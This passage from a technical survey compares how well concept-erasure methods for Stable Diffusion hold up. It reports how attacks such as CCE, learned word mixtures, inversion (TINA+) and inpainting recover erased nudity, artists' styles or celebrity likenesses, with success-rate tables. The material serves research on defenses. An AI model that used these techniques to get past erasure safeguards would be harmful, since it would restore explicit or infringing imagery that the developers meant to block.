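Methods that edit weights, such as UCE, usually start from a finite list of embeddings, and their effect on any other input depends on how strongly that input correlates with the listed embeddings. A projection acts on every input, but only along the directions it removes. Stable Diffusion 1.4's prompt embedding has 77 × 768 = 59,136 entries, so removing five directions at every position eliminates 385 degrees of freedom and leaves 58,751.

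The denoiser's output changes continuously with the prompt embedding, so if one embedding produces an unmistakable church, all embeddings close enough to it do too. The set of embeddings that produce a church therefore extends at least a little way in every direction from that embedding, and no low-rank subspace can contain it.

A projection can still succeed, because it only has to keep every projected vector out of A. The number of directions it must remove depends on the shape of A. Consider a single vector x with 768 entries, whose length the user can increase without limit. If the model draws a church whenever x · c exceeds 1, removing the direction c is enough. If it draws one whenever x has a component above 1 along any of 20 perpendicular directions, the projection must remove all 20. If it draws one whenever x is longer than 1, the projection must remove all 768 dimensions. In general,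 the smallest sufficient rank is 768 minus the dimension of the largest subspace that contains no vector in A.

Erasure could also succeed against someone who can only type prompts but fail against someone who runs the model locally. The vocabulary is finite, so typed prompts can produce only some of the vectors in A, whereas a local user can insert any vector.

### Related words and implied descriptions

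A related word may be far enough from the erased one to escape the edit. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on 5,056 prompts for everyday objects. After each method erased "vehicle", they prompted for cars, bicycles and other kinds of vehicle. CLIP still recognized a vehicle in 92% to 95% of the pictures, compared with 96% before erasure. In seven of the 11 broad categories, the rate stayed above 80% with every method.

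Some of these failures come from an incomplete list of concepts to erase rather than from the geometry of the embedding space, since a developer who wanted no cars could have listed them. But "red bird" also survived the erasure of "bird", even though it contains the erased word. With all six methods, erasure became weaker as a prompt's CLIP similarity to the target fell, a pattern that UCE's formula predicts.

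Even after Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants of "couch" at once, such as red couches and large couches, the models still drew couch-like objects. Erasing the variants one after another worked better, probably because each later edit acted on what the earlier edits had left.

Close synonyms seem to be less of a problem. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that UCE and ESD also suppressed synonyms of the objects they had erased. So did SAFER, the projection that Chen and colleagues computed from a picture. These results may overstate the suppression, because the classifier's first guess was right for only 58.5% of the pictures that the unmodified model generated from synonyms, such as "trash truck" for a garbage truck.

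A prompt can also describe a concept without using its name or a synonym. *Position* (2024) collected over 2,000 such prompts, for subjects like landmarks and logos. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) used similar descriptions to test five erasure methods on 206 concepts, after human judges checked that the descriptions fit. Most methods did noticeably worse on the descriptions than on prompts that named the concept. For example, after "dog" was erased, a description of a playful companion with a wagging tail still produced dogs. Chen and colleagues found with TRCE that the end-of-text embeddings can carry a concept that the prompt only implies, so no word in the description needs an embedding close to that of "dog".

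This route works better when words can specify the concept precisely. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) found that alternative phrasings recovered artistic styles easily but copyrighted content less easily, apparently because one description fits many different pictures. For example, a description of a plumber in a red cap could produce many plumbers who look nothing like Mario.

Editing the whole prompt embedding helps against paraphrases. Xiong and colleagues erased ten objects, one at a time, and prompted for each using paraphrases of its name. A detector found the object in 2.0% of pictures with Semantic Surgery, compared with 10.0% with Receler and 13.8% with MACE. But some of the paraphrases, such as "jetliner" for an airplane, were close to the name, so this was probably an easier test than the long descriptions in *EMMA*.

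### Mixtures of words and vectors that no text produces

A concept can also survive erasure through weak associations with many other words. Suppose c is the direction of "church", and 16 other words have vectors of length one with a component of 0.3 along c. The remaining parts of these vectors are at right angles to c and to each other. Each word's cosine with c is only 0.3, so an edit aimed at close neighbors of "church" would leave all 16 almost unchanged. But when the vectors are added, the components along c sum to 4.8, while the remaining parts sum to a vector of length √(16 × 0.91) ≈ 3.8, so the total's cosine with c is 0.78.

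*The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023) uses weighted sums of this kind, each over 50 vocabulary words, to explain what an unedited model associates with a concept. A user can't type such a sum because it is a single vector, not a sequence of words. But attention also forms weighted sums, so a string of loosely related words might have a similar effect inside the text encoder.

Someone with the model's weights can search for a vector anywhere in the embedding space, including far from the vocabulary. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) introduced CCE, an attack that learns a vector this way. CCE raised average recognition of erased objects across seven erasure methods from 9.89% to 57.94%. Concepts absent from the training data were much harder to produce, which suggests that the learned vectors mainly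 retrieve something the model already contains.

Learned vectors can differ greatly from the embeddings of real words. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* that learned vectors often have a length above 20, while ordinary token embeddings have a length of about 0.4. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap, and also reports that the learned vector's direction had little in common with those of ordinary adjectives.

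Kim and colleagues show that the meaning of a token embedding lies mainly in its direction. The closest tokens to "apple" by cosine similarity include "apples", "fruit" and "pear", while the closest by distance are mostly unrelated strings. Extra length mainly makes a vector less sensitive to its context. Each layer of the text encoder rescales its input to a standard size, so the position vector added to a very long vector has little effect. The layer then adds its own output, which barely changes the direction of a vector that long. On average, a layer turned these long vectors by 21 degrees, and turned learned vectors that Kim and colleagues held to an ordinary length by 34 degrees.

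This may explain why projection works poorly against unconstrained vectors. If a learned vector has a length of 20 and a projection removes 90% of its squared length, the remainder still has a length of 6.3, about 16 times that of an ordinary token, and the encoder then rescales it. The projection therefore changes the vector's direction but hardly weakens its influence. This is an inference, because Kim and colleagues studied vectors learned for ordinary subjects, such as pets, in models without erasure.

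### What erased models still associate with a concept

The fullest study of what erasure leaves behind is *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, by Chen and colleagues, a different group from the developers of SAFER and TRCE. They examined versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which a concept had been erased using ESD, UCE, FMN or SPM. FMN trains the model to stop attending to the concept's words, and SPM adds a small adapter.

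In each edited model, they looked for directions that still produced the concept, and required each direction to be a mixture of ordinary token embeddings v_i:

v = Σ_i α_i v_i, with every α_i ≥ 0

Because no weight can be negative, a word with a large weight adds to the mixture instead of canceling another word. Each new direction is also at right angles to all earlier ones, so it can't repeat them.

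The words with the largest weights are often easy to interpret. After "church" was erased, they included "abbey", biblical names and "kirk", a Scottish word for a church. The ESD model for "garbage truck" generated one for only 4% of ordinary prompts, but its mixtures still included "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill". For Van Gogh, the words included "oats", Monet's name and parts of Van Gogh's own name. Weaker erasure tended to leave the concept's name among these words, while stronger erasure left more indirect associations.

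These words are only a partial explanation because each mixture contains many others. In the first direction from the ESD models, 547 words made up 90% of the squared weights for church, 668 for Van Gogh and 1,455 for nudity. Chen and colleagues chose not to add a constraint favoring shorter lists. The word "kirk" may therefore be a good clue to what the direction represents but not enough to bring churches back by itself.

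For each of these three concepts, they tested the directions on 900 combinations of a prompt and a starting noise, all of which produced the concept in the original model. They counted an attempt as successful if any of five directions brought the concept back. In the ESD model for churches, the success rate rose from 9% with ordinary prompts to 91% with the directions. In ESD models for other objects, it reached 89% for parachutes, but only 31% for garbage trucks and 27% for tench, a kind of fish.

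Directions learned from an edited model also worked in unedited Stable Diffusion, where they produced the concept in 84% to 98% of attempts, depending on the concept and the erasure method. The associations therefore probably come from the original training and were left in place by erasure. If erasure had moved the concept to new embeddings, those embeddings would probably have had another meaning before the edit. The four methods change the denoiser but not the text encoder, so "abbey" and "kirk" have the same embeddings in the edited and original models. *VisualErase* (2026) makes the related point that redirecting a text condition need not remove the ability to generate the concept.

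Mixtures of words also transferred between edited models better than unconstrained vectors did. Mixtures learned from the ESD model produced nudity in 77% of attempts with the UCE model, compared with 18% for CCE's unconstrained vectors and 23% for ordinary prompts. The gap was smaller for churches, at 84% for mixtures and 70% for CCE. Mixtures may transfer better because they depend more on associations that all the models share and less on peculiarities of one edited model.

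### How far independent runs agree

A subspace found by one search might be an accident of that search. To test this, Chen and colleagues learned 18 separate subspaces for nudity in the ESD model, each with 100 directions. They split their example pictures in half in three ways and ran the search on every half with three random seeds. With perpendicular directions of length one as the columns of U and V, the overlap of two subspaces of rank r is

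‖UᵀV‖² / r

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For random subspaces of rank 100 in 768 dimensions, it averages 100/768 = 0.13.

Runs on different halves of the pictures had an average overlap of 0.31. Runs on the same half with different seeds had 0.32, so the choice of pictures made almost no difference. Two runs would be expected to have an overlap of 0.31 if they shared about 23 directions and chose the other 77 at random. They could also have this overlap if they partially shared many more directions.

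The comparison with random subspaces may exaggerate the agreement. All the directions are positive mixtures of the same vocabulary vectors, which may not be spread evenly over the space, so even subspaces for unrelated concepts might overlap by more than 0.13. Comparing the subspaces for nudity with subspaces for churches would show how much of the agreement is specific to the concept.

Different runs had similar effects even though they overlapped only modestly. In a smaller test with 60 cases, the first direction of each run restored the concept in 62% of cases on average, compared with 15% for ordinary prompts. Allowing a choice among the first 30 directions raised this to 89% and made the results of different runs more alike. Some of the increase comes from having more attempts.

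Chen and colleagues conclude that part of the concept remains and that a search can reliably recover it. They explicitly do not claim that the subspace is unique or that the concept's whole representation is linear. The overlap of 0.31 supports this caution, because it would be close to 1 if nudity filled one particular subspace of rank 100 and the search always found it.

### Projecting the directions out

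The same directions can be used as a defense. In SubDefense, Chen and colleagues project them out of every row of the token embedding table and out of any new vector that a user inserts. Unlike the projections in SAFREE and CE-SDWV, this happens before the text encoder processes the prompt.

They designed it to be added to other erasure methods, but they also tried it alone on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. For nudity, they used prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that Kim and Qi note needs no access to the denoiser. For churches, they learned new mixtures of words. The table gives the attack success rates.

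| Directions removed | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Church, learned mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.89% | 100% |
| 10 | 89.47% | 80% |
| 20 | 76.84% | 78.33% |
| 50 | 60% | 55% |
| 100 | 38.94% | 46.67% |
| 150 | 23.16% | 21.67% |
| 200 | 8.42% | 10% |

Attack success falls steadily in both columns, with no sudden drop. Removing 200 directions, or 26% of the token embeddings' dimensions, still doesn't stop every attack. The two columns are surprisingly similar, given that nudity seems a much broader concept than churches, but they come from different attacks.

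SubDefense works better on a model that another method has already edited. Removing 100 directions from the ESD model reduced Ring-A-Bell's success rate for nudity from 57.9% to 4.2%. On models edited with UCE, removing 20 directions reduced the rate at which learned mixtures restored nudity from 82% to 34%, and removing 80 more lowered it only to 28%.

The projection also helps less when the person choosing the input has more freedom. In the ESD model, removing 100 directions lowered the success rate of ordinary prompts about nudity from 18.1% to zero. The success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk, which adds existing tokens to a prompt, fell from 51.1% to 4.6%. Newly learned mixtures still succeeded in 42.3% of attempts, down from 97.6%, and CCE in 75.7%, down from 85.1%. Chen and colleagues repeated the searches for mixtures and for CCE after the projection, so they were testing whether any usable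 vectors remained, not whether the old ones still worked.

The low success rate for UnlearnDiffAtk depends on the starting prompts. When Chen and colleagues used I2P prompts instead of their own, the same projection lowered the attack's success rate from 74.5% to 41.1%.

The next table shows what is needed to stop CCE. The CLIP scores are for ordinary COCO captions, and a dash marks an unreported combination.

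| Directions removed from the ESD model | CCE success rate, nudity | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.11% | 30.13 |
| 100 | 75.67% | 29.58 |
| 200 | – | 28.54 |
| 230 | 65.78% | – |
| 270 | 37.44% | – |
| 300 | – | 26.15 |
| 320 | 28.11% | – |
| 350 | 18.11% | 24.72 |
| 390 | 8.89% | – |

Removing 100 directions reduces image quality only slightly, but most CCE attacks still succeed. Chen and colleagues had to remove 390 of the 768 dimensions to push the attack success rate below 10%. The CLIP score had already dropped to 24.72 with 350 removed, so the model no longer followed ordinary captions well.

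### Nudity, Van Gogh and churches

Chen and colleagues also compared the three concepts under the same projection. Each cell below gives the success rate for ordinary prompts, then for learned mixtures, then for new mixtures after 100 directions were removed.

| Concept | ESD | UCE | SPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 18.8%, 97.6%, 42.3% | 23.0%, 81.7%, 28.0% | 22.6%, 74.9%, 50.8% |
| Van Gogh | 5.8%, 81.0%, 17.0% | 71.4%, 98.3%, 14.3% | 43.8%, 82.8%, 12.3% |
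| Church | 9.3%, 91.3%, 40.2% | 6.6%, 82.7%, 3.2% | 43.8%, 84.9%, 23.8% |

Nudity has the highest success rate after projection in all three models, and its mixtures contain more words than those of the other concepts. Both results fit the view that nudity takes many forms, but the evidence is only suggestive because each concept has a separate classifier with its own errors.

Van Gogh's style was the easiest to project out of two of the models, even though the style test was lenient toward attacks, counting a success whenever the classifier placed Van Gogh among its three most likely styles. One reason may be that his name made up more of what was left of the concept after erasure. A projection can remove a name and its close variants with relatively few directions. In the UCE model, where ordinary prompts still produced his style in 71% of cases, the learned mixtures were also closest to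 the original concept, with a CLIP similarity of 0.74 compared with 0.61 in the ESD model.

Removing the directions affected similar painters unevenly. Removing 20 directions from the ESD model for Van Gogh lowered the CLIP score of pictures requested in his style by 0.80. The score also fell by 0.49 for Monet and 0.44 for Picasso, but rose by 0.42 for Cézanne and hardly changed for paintings in no particular style. With 50 directions, the drop for Van Gogh grew to 1.19, while the drop for Monet shrank to 0.39. Each figure is based on only 60 pictures, so the smaller differences may be noise.

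### Why so many directions are needed

One explanation for the slow decline is that the concept occupies many dimensions. New mixtures still work after 100 directions are removed, even though they can't use anything in the removed subspace. Nguyen and colleagues likewise kept finding new vectors for narrow concepts after erasing earlier ones. If so, removing enough directions would eventually erase the whole concept, but it would also remove much of what other concepts need.

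The slow decline could also come from nonlinearity. The curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t) has only one parameter, t, but its points span 100 dimensions. If the inputs that produce a concept lie along a curve like this, a linear projection must remove 100 directions to cover inputs that a nonlinear method could describe with one number. The text encoder's twelve nonlinear layers make such shapes plausible, since they can map very different combinations of token embeddings to nearly the same output.

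Imperfect search could produce the same pattern even for a concept with only one direction, c. If each learned direction had a cosine of 0.1 with c, removing one would take away 1% of c's squared length. Removing a hundred such directions, all at right angles to one another, would eliminate c completely, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. The rank would then measure how inefficiently the search had found c.

There is good evidence that the search is imperfect. Learned mixtures restored nudity in the ESD model in 97.6% of attempts when the vocabulary was limited to words similar to the target, but in only 28.3% with the full vocabulary. The full vocabulary allows every mixture the smaller one does, since the extra words can be given zero weight, so the search missed better inputs that were available. It can therefore also miss directions that a defense should remove.

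Imperfect search is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. The first direction alone restored nudity in 62% of cases, so it must capture a good part of what the denoiser responds to. If the concept had only one direction, removing the first one found should have made later ones much less effective. Chen and colleagues leave open why some attacks still succeed. Besides nonlinearity, they list as possible reasons linear directions they failed to find, the optimization of the attacks, and classifier errors.

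CCE may fail at high ranks because the text encoder is losing its ability to convey anything, including nudity. Removing the first 230 directions lowers the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points, while removing the next 40 lowers it by another 28. The CLIP score also falls much faster after the first 200 directions. One could test this explanation by removing the same number of random directions, or directions learned for an unrelated concept, and running CCE again. If success fell just as far, the figure of 390 would not measure the size of the concept.

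The number of directions that must be removed also depends on where the projection is applied. CE-SDWV removed five directions from the prompt embedding of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the Ring-A-Bell attack then succeeded in 0.9% of attempts. Removing 100 directions from the token embedding table left a success rate of 38.9%. The two papers may have used different Ring-A-Bell prompts, and results for this attack vary widely between papers, but the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The text encoder can assemble a concept from many combinations of words, and a projection of the table has to block each one. At the encoder's output, many of those combinations may have converged on the same few directions.

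## What remains in the image network

Editing the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4 changes only about 2% of the denoiser's weights, and projecting the prompt embedding changes none. Neither method alters the layers that build shapes, textures and colors. If those layers still encode what a concept looks like, someone might be able to generate the concept by supplying part of a picture instead of a prompt.

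### Avoidance and removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two possible effects of erasure methods. In avoidance, the model can still draw the concept, but the prompt no longer leads to it. In removal, pictures of the concept become unlikely whatever the input. Ordinary prompts aren't enough to tell the two apart, because a diffusion model draws something coherent even for a string of random letters. A model that responds to "church" with a landscape may be unable to draw churches, or it may only have lost the link between churches and the word.

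In classifier-free guidance, the prompt affects the image only through the difference between the model's prediction with the prompt and its prediction with an empty prompt. Avoidance mainly changes that difference and can leave the empty-prompt prediction almost unchanged. The empty-prompt prediction reflects what the model has learned about pictures in general, including pictures of the concept.

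Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three artistic styles. UCE and RECE use a formula to edit keys and values. ESD retrains the denoiser to steer away from the concept, either in the cross-attention layers alone (ESD-x) or more broadly (ESD-u). Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on pictures of the concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to generate the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that restore the concept and trains the model against them.

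The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased object, except in the last column, which covers objects that should remain. It excludes the styles. The same classifier recognized 78% of the unmodified model's pictures.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned text vector | UnlearnDiffAtk | Picture begun by the original model | Added noise | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
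| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

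All seven methods pass the test with ordinary prompts. However, a learned text vector raises recognition to 71.2% under UCE, almost the rate for the unmodified model, but to only 6.3% under STEREO. The two versions of ESD share a training objective but change different weights, and the version that changes only the cross-attention weights leaves the concept about twice as easy to recover.

The three methods that best resist learned vectors also do the most damage to other objects. But that damage can't fully explain their resistance, because after gradient ascent the model keeps about two thirds of its accuracy on other objects and almost none on the erased one.

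Lu and colleagues also tracked what the models produced in place of the concept as the erasure was strengthened. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one nearby alternative, while the ESD models produced much more varied pictures, like those from an empty prompt. This fits the distinction between removal and avoidance, but they caution that avoidance can also produce consistent replacements. They don't treat the categories as absolute, since STEREO looks like removal when the input is text but less so when it is an unfinished picture.

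### Starting from part of a picture

Lu and colleagues tested recovery from an unfinished picture by running the original model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and letting the edited model finish. The table shows the results after 10 steps. After 5 steps, a classifier still recognized the object in 42.7% of pictures from UCE and 36.5% from RECE. UnlearnDiffAtk had succeeded against RECE only 7.2% of the time, so RECE's resistance to adversarial text is weak evidence of what its denoiser can draw. For STEREO, the rate rose from 3.2% after 5 steps to 21.2% after 10.

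The unfinished picture contains some information about the object, such as its rough layout. But the gradient ascent model started from the same kind of picture and completed the object in only 3.2% of cases, so in the other models the edited network must have supplied much of what made the object recognizable.

In the inpainting test, Lu and colleagues covered a square in the middle of a picture of the concept and had each model fill it in. A classifier recognized the object in 62% to 69% of the edited models' results and 78% of the unmodified model's. But the square covers only 19% of the picture and the classifier saw all of it, so it could often recognize a church from the visible part alone. The CLIP score inside the square is a better measure, and it was 29.5 for the unmodified model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector and 22.7 for STEREO. Task Vector had resisted learned text vectors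 well, yet it filled in recognizable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

In the noise test, Lu and colleagues added extra noise after every denoising step, which lets the picture drift off the path the edited model would normally follow. They generated 24 pictures for each prompt and kept the one with the highest CLIP score for the erased concept. This selection could produce much of the increase. If each picture independently had a 4% chance of showing the concept, at least one of 24 would show it 62% of the time. Standard samplers that add a normal amount of noise also gave 17% to 18% for UCE, not far below the 21.9% with extra noise. Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that noise gives the erased concept a positive probability, but the same is true of almost any picture, so the measured rates matter more. The test did bring back some churches that both text attacks had failed to recover.

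The probe TINA+ uses no text and relies instead on inversion, which finds a starting noise from which a model reproduces a given picture. *VisualErase* reports that TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 76% of attempts on the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, in 60% to 74% on seven edited versions and in 46% after erasure with STEREO. Erasure made practically no difference for nudity, which TINA+ recovered in 42.4% of attempts on the unmodified model and in 39% to 47.5% after eight erasure methods. After STEREO erased Taylor Swift's identity, six text-based attacks never recovered it, but TINA+ still did in 94% of attempts.

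These rates may overstate what the network has retained about the concept. The starting noise is 16,384 numbers, enough to encode much of the picture, so the network might reproduce a nude from its general ability to draw skin and bodies. Inverting pictures of something the model never saw in training would show how much the noise contributes. Either way, the network can still render these pictures after an edit that makes the prompts fail.

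Removing a concept from the prompt embedding can therefore leave the image network able to generate it. How much this matters depends on what users can supply besides a prompt. Anyone running the model locally can start from an unfinished image or from noise they choose, and services that edit uploaded images give users some of the same control.

### Training against recovered concepts

In adversarial training, the developer keeps the model's weights fixed while searching for embeddings that still produce the concept, then trains the model to draw something else from those embeddings. The developer repeats both steps on the updated model to try to block more ways of producing the concept.

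The search takes a lot of computation because a good embedding has to work for many noise patterns and denoising steps. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared searches that used 100, 10 and 1 random samples of noise and denoising step. The average CLIP scores of the resulting pictures for the concept were 26.2, 25.0 and 23.8. With fewer samples, the model is therefore trained against embeddings that represent the concept less well.

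The S-GRACE method uses a single sample but also keeps each embedding's meaning in CLIP close to that of the concept, which raises the score to 24.7. It then trains the text encoder, not the denoiser, to move the embeddings toward a related but harmless meaning while keeping the outputs for 16 other prompts unchanged. Erasing a concept takes 4 minutes, compared with 40 for STEREO and 1,170 for AdvUnlearn.

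For nudity, the average success rate over ordinary prompts and three attacks was 8.8% with S-GRACE, 16.4% with AdvUnlearn and 18.0% with STEREO. But S-GRACE also lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions from 31.3 to 29.4. It was much less effective for violence and illegal activity, where the success rates were 22.5% and 50.7%. The embeddings found for these two concepts represented them poorly in every round, so training had little of either concept to remove.

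When Yin and colleagues stopped preserving the other prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity fell to zero, but FID rose to 87 and the pictures were no longer coherent.

S-GRACE is also vulnerable to CCE, the attack that learns an unconstrained vector. CCE restored nudity in 59.9% of attempts against S-GRACE, 57.8% against AdvUnlearn and 71.1% against R.A.C.E., a method that trains the denoiser, but only 5.6% against STEREO. Changing the denoiser is therefore not enough by itself to stop CCE. Yin and colleagues attribute STEREO's advantage to its use of CCE's search during training. STEREO is still vulnerable to TINA+, an attack its training doesn't include.

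Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, attribute part of the problem to representing the concept with a single word. After ESD erased "nudity", the model's noise predictions changed considerably for one close synonym but little for three less closely related words. AEGIS instead learns an embedding meant to lie near the center of the concept and trains the denoiser to steer away from it. Adding this learned target to ESD reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 76.1% to 26.1%.

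To protect other concepts, AEGIS applies a projection to the training steps. Let g be the gradient of the erasure loss and let d be the difference between the current weights and the original ones. A training step moves the weights along −g. If g · d is negative, the step would take them farther from their original values, and AEGIS replaces g with

g − ω (g · d / ‖d‖²) d

With ω = 1, this is an orthogonal projection, and a small step leaves the distance from the original weights unchanged. AEGIS starts with ω at 0 and raises it gradually, so the weights can move freely in early steps. Without the adjustment, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity was 26.2% instead of 8.5%, and FID was 19.8 instead of 17.4. Unlike the projections applied to embeddings, this one does not require the concept to occupy a subspace.

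On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEGIS held the success rates of three text attacks to between 3.5% and 12.1% for nudity, 10% and 36% for Van Gogh, and 6% and 28% for churches. FID rose from 16.7 to between 17.3 and 19.1. AEGIS did worse on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the attacks succeeded 12.7% to 35.9% of the time for nudity. Li and colleagues suggest that the newer model's different text encoder and training data leave its concepts more entangled, but they don't test this directly.

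AEGIS outperformed STEREO on nearly every measure in these tests, but other papers report very different results for STEREO. The table gives success rates for the same two attacks.

| Source of the STEREO figures | Nudity, P4D | Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | Van Gogh, P4D | Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 29.6% | 31.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | 45.8% | 14.1% | 48% | 30% |
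| *VisualErase* | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Differences in classifiers, attack settings and training probably all contribute. For Van Gogh, the reported results for STEREO differ by more than most of the improvements these papers claim for their own methods.

### Redirecting the picture

*VisualErase* introduces a method of the same name that starts from pictures instead of words. It pairs each picture of the concept with an edited version that lacks it. The edit adds clothes to a nude figure, replaces a celebrity's face, or turns a Van Gogh painting into a realistic image of the same scene.

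The denoiser then learns to turn a noisy version of the first picture into the second. Let z be the compressed original, z′ the compressed edited version and n random noise. The noisy picture is

z_t = α_t z + σ_t n

where α_t and σ_t set the proportions of picture and noise at step t. If the denoiser predicts noise m, its estimate of the clean picture is (z_t − σ_t m) / α_t. Setting this estimate equal to z′ gives the noise that the denoiser should predict:

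m = (z_t − α_t z′) / σ_t = n + (α_t / σ_t)(z − z′)

Where the two pictures agree, the target is the true noise, so the network has to learn new behavior only where they differ. For example, suppose one number is 0.5 in the original picture and 0.2 in the edited one, with α_t = 0.8 and σ_t = 0.6. The target is then the true noise plus 0.4, and removing that much noise gives 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Training applies this target once with the original prompt and once with an empty one. It also keeps the denoiser's predictions for the edited pictures close to those of the original model. Tests on Van Gogh show what each part contributes.

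| Training | TINA+ success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 66% | 16.0 |
| Empty prompt only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both prompts | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both prompts, with predictions for edited pictures preserved | 0% | 14.7 |

Training on the prompt alone leaves most of the style recoverable, even though it uses the same picture pairs and changes all the attention layers. Training on the empty prompt removes almost all of the style. One would expect this if avoidance leaves the prediction for an empty prompt almost unchanged.

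The choice of which weights to change also matters. When training used the full objective but changed only the keys and values, TINA+ still succeeded in 46% of attempts. Changing all of each cross-attention layer, including the queries and outputs, reduced this to 2%. Changing only the self-attention layers, through which parts of the picture exchange information, reduced it to zero, but UnlearnDiffAtk then succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts. These results suggest that the keys and values, which UCE and most other closed-form methods edit, offer too little control over what the image network can draw. They don't place the style in any particular layer, because changing any of several sets of weights can suppress it.

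The final version updates all the attention layers for styles and celebrities. Across seven attacks, including TINA+, the highest success rate was 0% for Van Gogh, 8% for Taylor Swift and 0.1% for nudity. FID rose from 14.0 to 14.7 for Van Gogh and to 15.5 for nudity, while the CLIP score barely changed.

*VisualErase* shares most of its authors with TINA+, and its training on the empty prompt targets the weakness that TINA+ exploits. An attack designed for *VisualErase* would be a harder test. The training pairs also teach the model to replace a painted look with a realistic one, which could degrade images in the styles of similar painters without changing FID or CLIP scores much.

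The nudity result also depends on what counts as success. The edited model sometimes covers the body with a blur instead of clothes, and *VisualErase* counts this as erased. It uses a vision-language model as its judge because NudeNet often labeled censored pictures as nude. Counting blurred bodies as successes is reasonable if the goal is to prevent explicit pictures, but blurring a body is different from drawing a clothed person.

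### Sparse features inside the denoiser

Adversarial training and picture pairs can change the denoiser without identifying where it represents a concept. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for that representation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation x, a vector inside a larger network, as a sum

x ≈ b + Σ_i a_i d_i

where b is a constant and each feature i has a fixed direction d_i. The dictionary contains thousands of features, but only a few have a nonzero strength a_i for any one activation. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as a texture or a kind of object.

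Removing a feature differs from projecting out its direction. For example, if feature 1 has direction (1, 0), feature 2 has direction (0.6, 0.8), and only feature 2 is active, with strength 2, then the activation is (1.2, 1.6). Projecting out feature 1's direction gives (0, 1.6), which damages feature 2. Subtracting feature 1's contribution changes nothing, because its strength is zero. A sparse autoencoder can therefore preserve a related concept that projection would damage, provided it has assigned the activation to the right feature.

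In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two transformer-based image models, a type now common. They tested whether a single feature could identify nudity in generated pictures, choosing the feature on one set of human-labeled pictures and testing it on another. They report that the feature gives an interpretable signal for nudity, so one feature can be enough to detect the concept. They describe the result as a controlled demonstration, not a validated moderation tool, and it doesn't show that removing the feature would stop a model from generating nudity.

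Single features can also add content. D-Scope finds a feature by comparing a text query, such as "red dress", with the image patches that activate each feature most. It then adds the feature's direction to the activations in the relevant region. Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 edits and compared it with a dense direction computed from the difference in activations between an original and a target picture. In the best configurations, one feature achieved 78% to 86% of the dense direction's gain in similarity to the query. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the strength that worked best in each case.

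Features that matched the query better didn't consistently leave the rest of the picture more intact. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because they choose a feature by what activates it, while the side effects depend on how its direction affects later layers.

The autoencoder may also miss the concept, since accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful set of separate concepts. One autoencoder reconstructed 99.97% of the variance in its activations but used only 1.5% of its features.

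Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, used sparse features to remove concepts. They worked mainly with SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, and with existing autoencoders for four of its cross-attention blocks. They scored each feature by its share of the total activation on prompts with the concept minus its share on other prompts. The highest-scoring feature determined which block to edit.

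In the preliminary examples, suppressing one feature removed nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches was not enough to remove them. A concept's breadth in text can differ from its breadth in the image network, which may explain why nudity was easier to remove even though it can seem the broader concept. Many descriptions may lead to the same visible body parts, while a church can consist of a tower, windows, an altar and other elements that have their own features.

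The full method suppresses every feature whose score is at least 20% of the highest, then trains the block to reproduce the corrected output, which makes the edit part of the weights. The suppression goes beyond setting features to zero. For nudity, Xiahou and colleagues multiplied the strongest feature by −8, which subtracts nine times its original contribution. This may be because other blocks also contribute to the concept, and a reversed signal from this block helps cancel their contributions.

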